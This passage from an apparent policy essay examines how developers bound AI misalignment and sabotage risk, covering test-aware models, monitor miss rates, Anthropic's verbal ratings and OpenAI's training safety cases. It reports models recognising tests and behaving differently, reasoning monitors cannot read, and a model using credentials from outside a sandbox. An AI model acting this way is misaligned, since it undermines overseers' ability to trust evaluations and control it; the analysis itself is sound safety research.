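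To see what this does to the bound, take the worst case, a model that never attempts sabotage when it suspects a test. Let *t* be the share of tests in which it is suspicious and *u* the share of real tasks in which it is. Only unsuspicious trials can reveal a failure, so the failure rate in real use can be higher than the rate in tests by a factor of

(1 − *u*) / (1 − *t*)

With *t* at 96%, a record of 30,000 clean trials supports these bounds:

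| Share of real tasks in which the model suspects a test | Upper bound on the failure rate in real use |
| --- | --- |
| 96% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 800 |
| 0% | 1 in 400 |

If the model is as suspicious in real use as in tests, the original bound still holds, because the model will behave equally well in both. The bound weakens when the model can tell tests from real use. AISI's 96% figure covers only tests, so it doesn't establish that the model can do this. Developers would need to measure suspicion in ordinary use as well. Raman and colleagues were right to define their proposed limit by how reliably a model tells tests from real use.

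Even the 1 in 400 figure depends on the assumption that the 4% of trials in which the model did not suspect a test resemble real opportunities for sabotage. Those may be the trials in which it had nothing to gain from sabotage. If a model recognised every test, *t* would be 100% and no number of clean trials would set a bound.

A developer can avoid part of this difficulty by testing its safeguards instead of the model's intentions. It can instruct a model to attempt sabotage and count how often its monitoring system catches the attempt. If the system catches all of 3,000 staged attempts, its miss rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would miss about one attempt every ten years in the earlier example of 100 real attempts a year. This estimate is valid even if the model would misbehave, provided the model tries as hard in the test as it would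 in a real attempt.

Monitoring is getting harder too. Developers commonly use one AI model to read another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that let such monitors catch bad behaviour. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitor's miss rate on this year's model may therefore underestimate its miss rate on the next.

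### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

Anthropic reaches its misalignment ratings by making a series of claims, gathering evidence for each, and then judging the overall risk in words, rather than through a calculation like these. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the argument begins, and the company's February 2026 Risk Report uses the same structure.

Anthropic's first claim is about what to expect before testing, based on earlier models, training incentives, and how hard it is to produce a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. Next, Anthropic claims that its alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and only limited, context-dependent misalignment. It then argues that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks.

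This last claim supports the one before it, because testers can take a model's good behaviour more or less at face value as long as it lacks the ability to fool them. That support weakens as models become more capable, so developers have to rely more on the alignment assessment just as it becomes easier to fool. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines the relevant abilities, including reasoning that monitors cannot read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but higher than for previous models, and that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that some of its statements applied only to failures like those it had already found in this model, and not to all future alignment risks.

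In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents and did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one. Withholding a model reduces the risk of sabotage less than the risk of misuse, because Anthropic expects the sabotage threat to arise first from models that AI companies use heavily themselves.

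A rating can reasonably rise because of uncertainty alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is 99% sure that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. Its average estimate is about 1 in 9,100. If the incidents lead it to raise the probability of the higher figure from 1% to 10%, the average becomes about 1 in 990, roughly nine times higher, even though the most likely value is unchanged. Readers of Anthropic's rating can't tell whether something like this happened, or how large the change was.

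The words are also easy to mix up. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary described the alignment risk as "low" while the main text said "very low". Someone who read only the summary could not have detected this small editing error. Two months later, Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low", this time because its assessment had changed.

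The reports deserve credit for publishing the evidence behind the ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of the reports but changed his mind. He found a lot of new information in the August report, "some of it rather alarming", that Anthropic did not have to disclose. An outside expert could use this evidence to form an independent estimate.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

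On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying safety cases earlier, while a model is still in training. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

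The guidelines cover a period that Google DeepMind's acceptance conditions leave out. Bu Shuqing describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation must address how the company trains the model to be aligned, contains it and monitors it. Developers should track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, testing and internal use, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

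A member of another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Next, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause all the affected runs.

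The conditions for pausing in Bu's account are events, such as an unanswered alert or a veto, rather than estimated levels of risk. This is practical for alerts, because people can see that one has gone unanswered for too long without estimating the chance of catastrophe. But a leader deciding whether to veto must still judge, after reading the case and the dissent, how much risk is too much, and two leaders could agree on all the evidence and vote differently. A stated limit on risk would give them a common standard.

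The procedure also needs people who are willing to object. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a 2026 letter to the company's oversight bodies, three dismissed employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, said that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. One of the three had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. They give one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the effect, the dissenting reports will be a weaker check than the written procedure suggests.

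OpenAI has since proposed shared rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed capability levels. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, says the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open the threshold and what it would take to pass.

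### Whether to put numbers on these judgments

The main objection to a number is that nobody could justify it. Well-informed people could put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 or at 1 in 100,000, and no existing record would show who was closer. Weather forecasters soon find out whether it rains on about a tenth of the days they give a 10% chance of rain, but forecasters of loss of control get no such feedback. A figure of 1 in 1,000 may also circulate without its assumptions, such as that the model was not gaming its tests, and officials may treat it as a measurement.

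These are good reasons to distrust a precise estimate, but a verbal estimate such as "low" rests on the same evidence as 1 in 1,000 would. The word also hides how much people who agree on it may disagree about the size of the risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung mention "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as an example of a verbal threshold, and note that such thresholds appear to be very uncommon in regulation. Numerical estimates can also be combined. If five developers each created a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 200, but nobody can add up five "low" risks.

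A developer could answer much of the objection by publishing a range and defining its terms. Anthropic could say, for instance, that "very low" means an average estimate below 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" means one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. It could also list the assumptions that most affect its estimate. The range would be wide and experts would dispute it, but they would agree on what Anthropic was claiming.

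A numerical limit on misalignment risk can already give a developer grounds to stop, but staying below it would be weak grounds to go ahead. Clean tests cannot show that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Failed tests are harder to dismiss. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios (about 1 in 32), down from 39% for Claude Mythos 5. This misbehaviour is much milder than sabotage. The figure could overstate what happens in real use, since a model might break rules in a test because it realises that nothing is at stake, but the developer would have to produce evidence for that.
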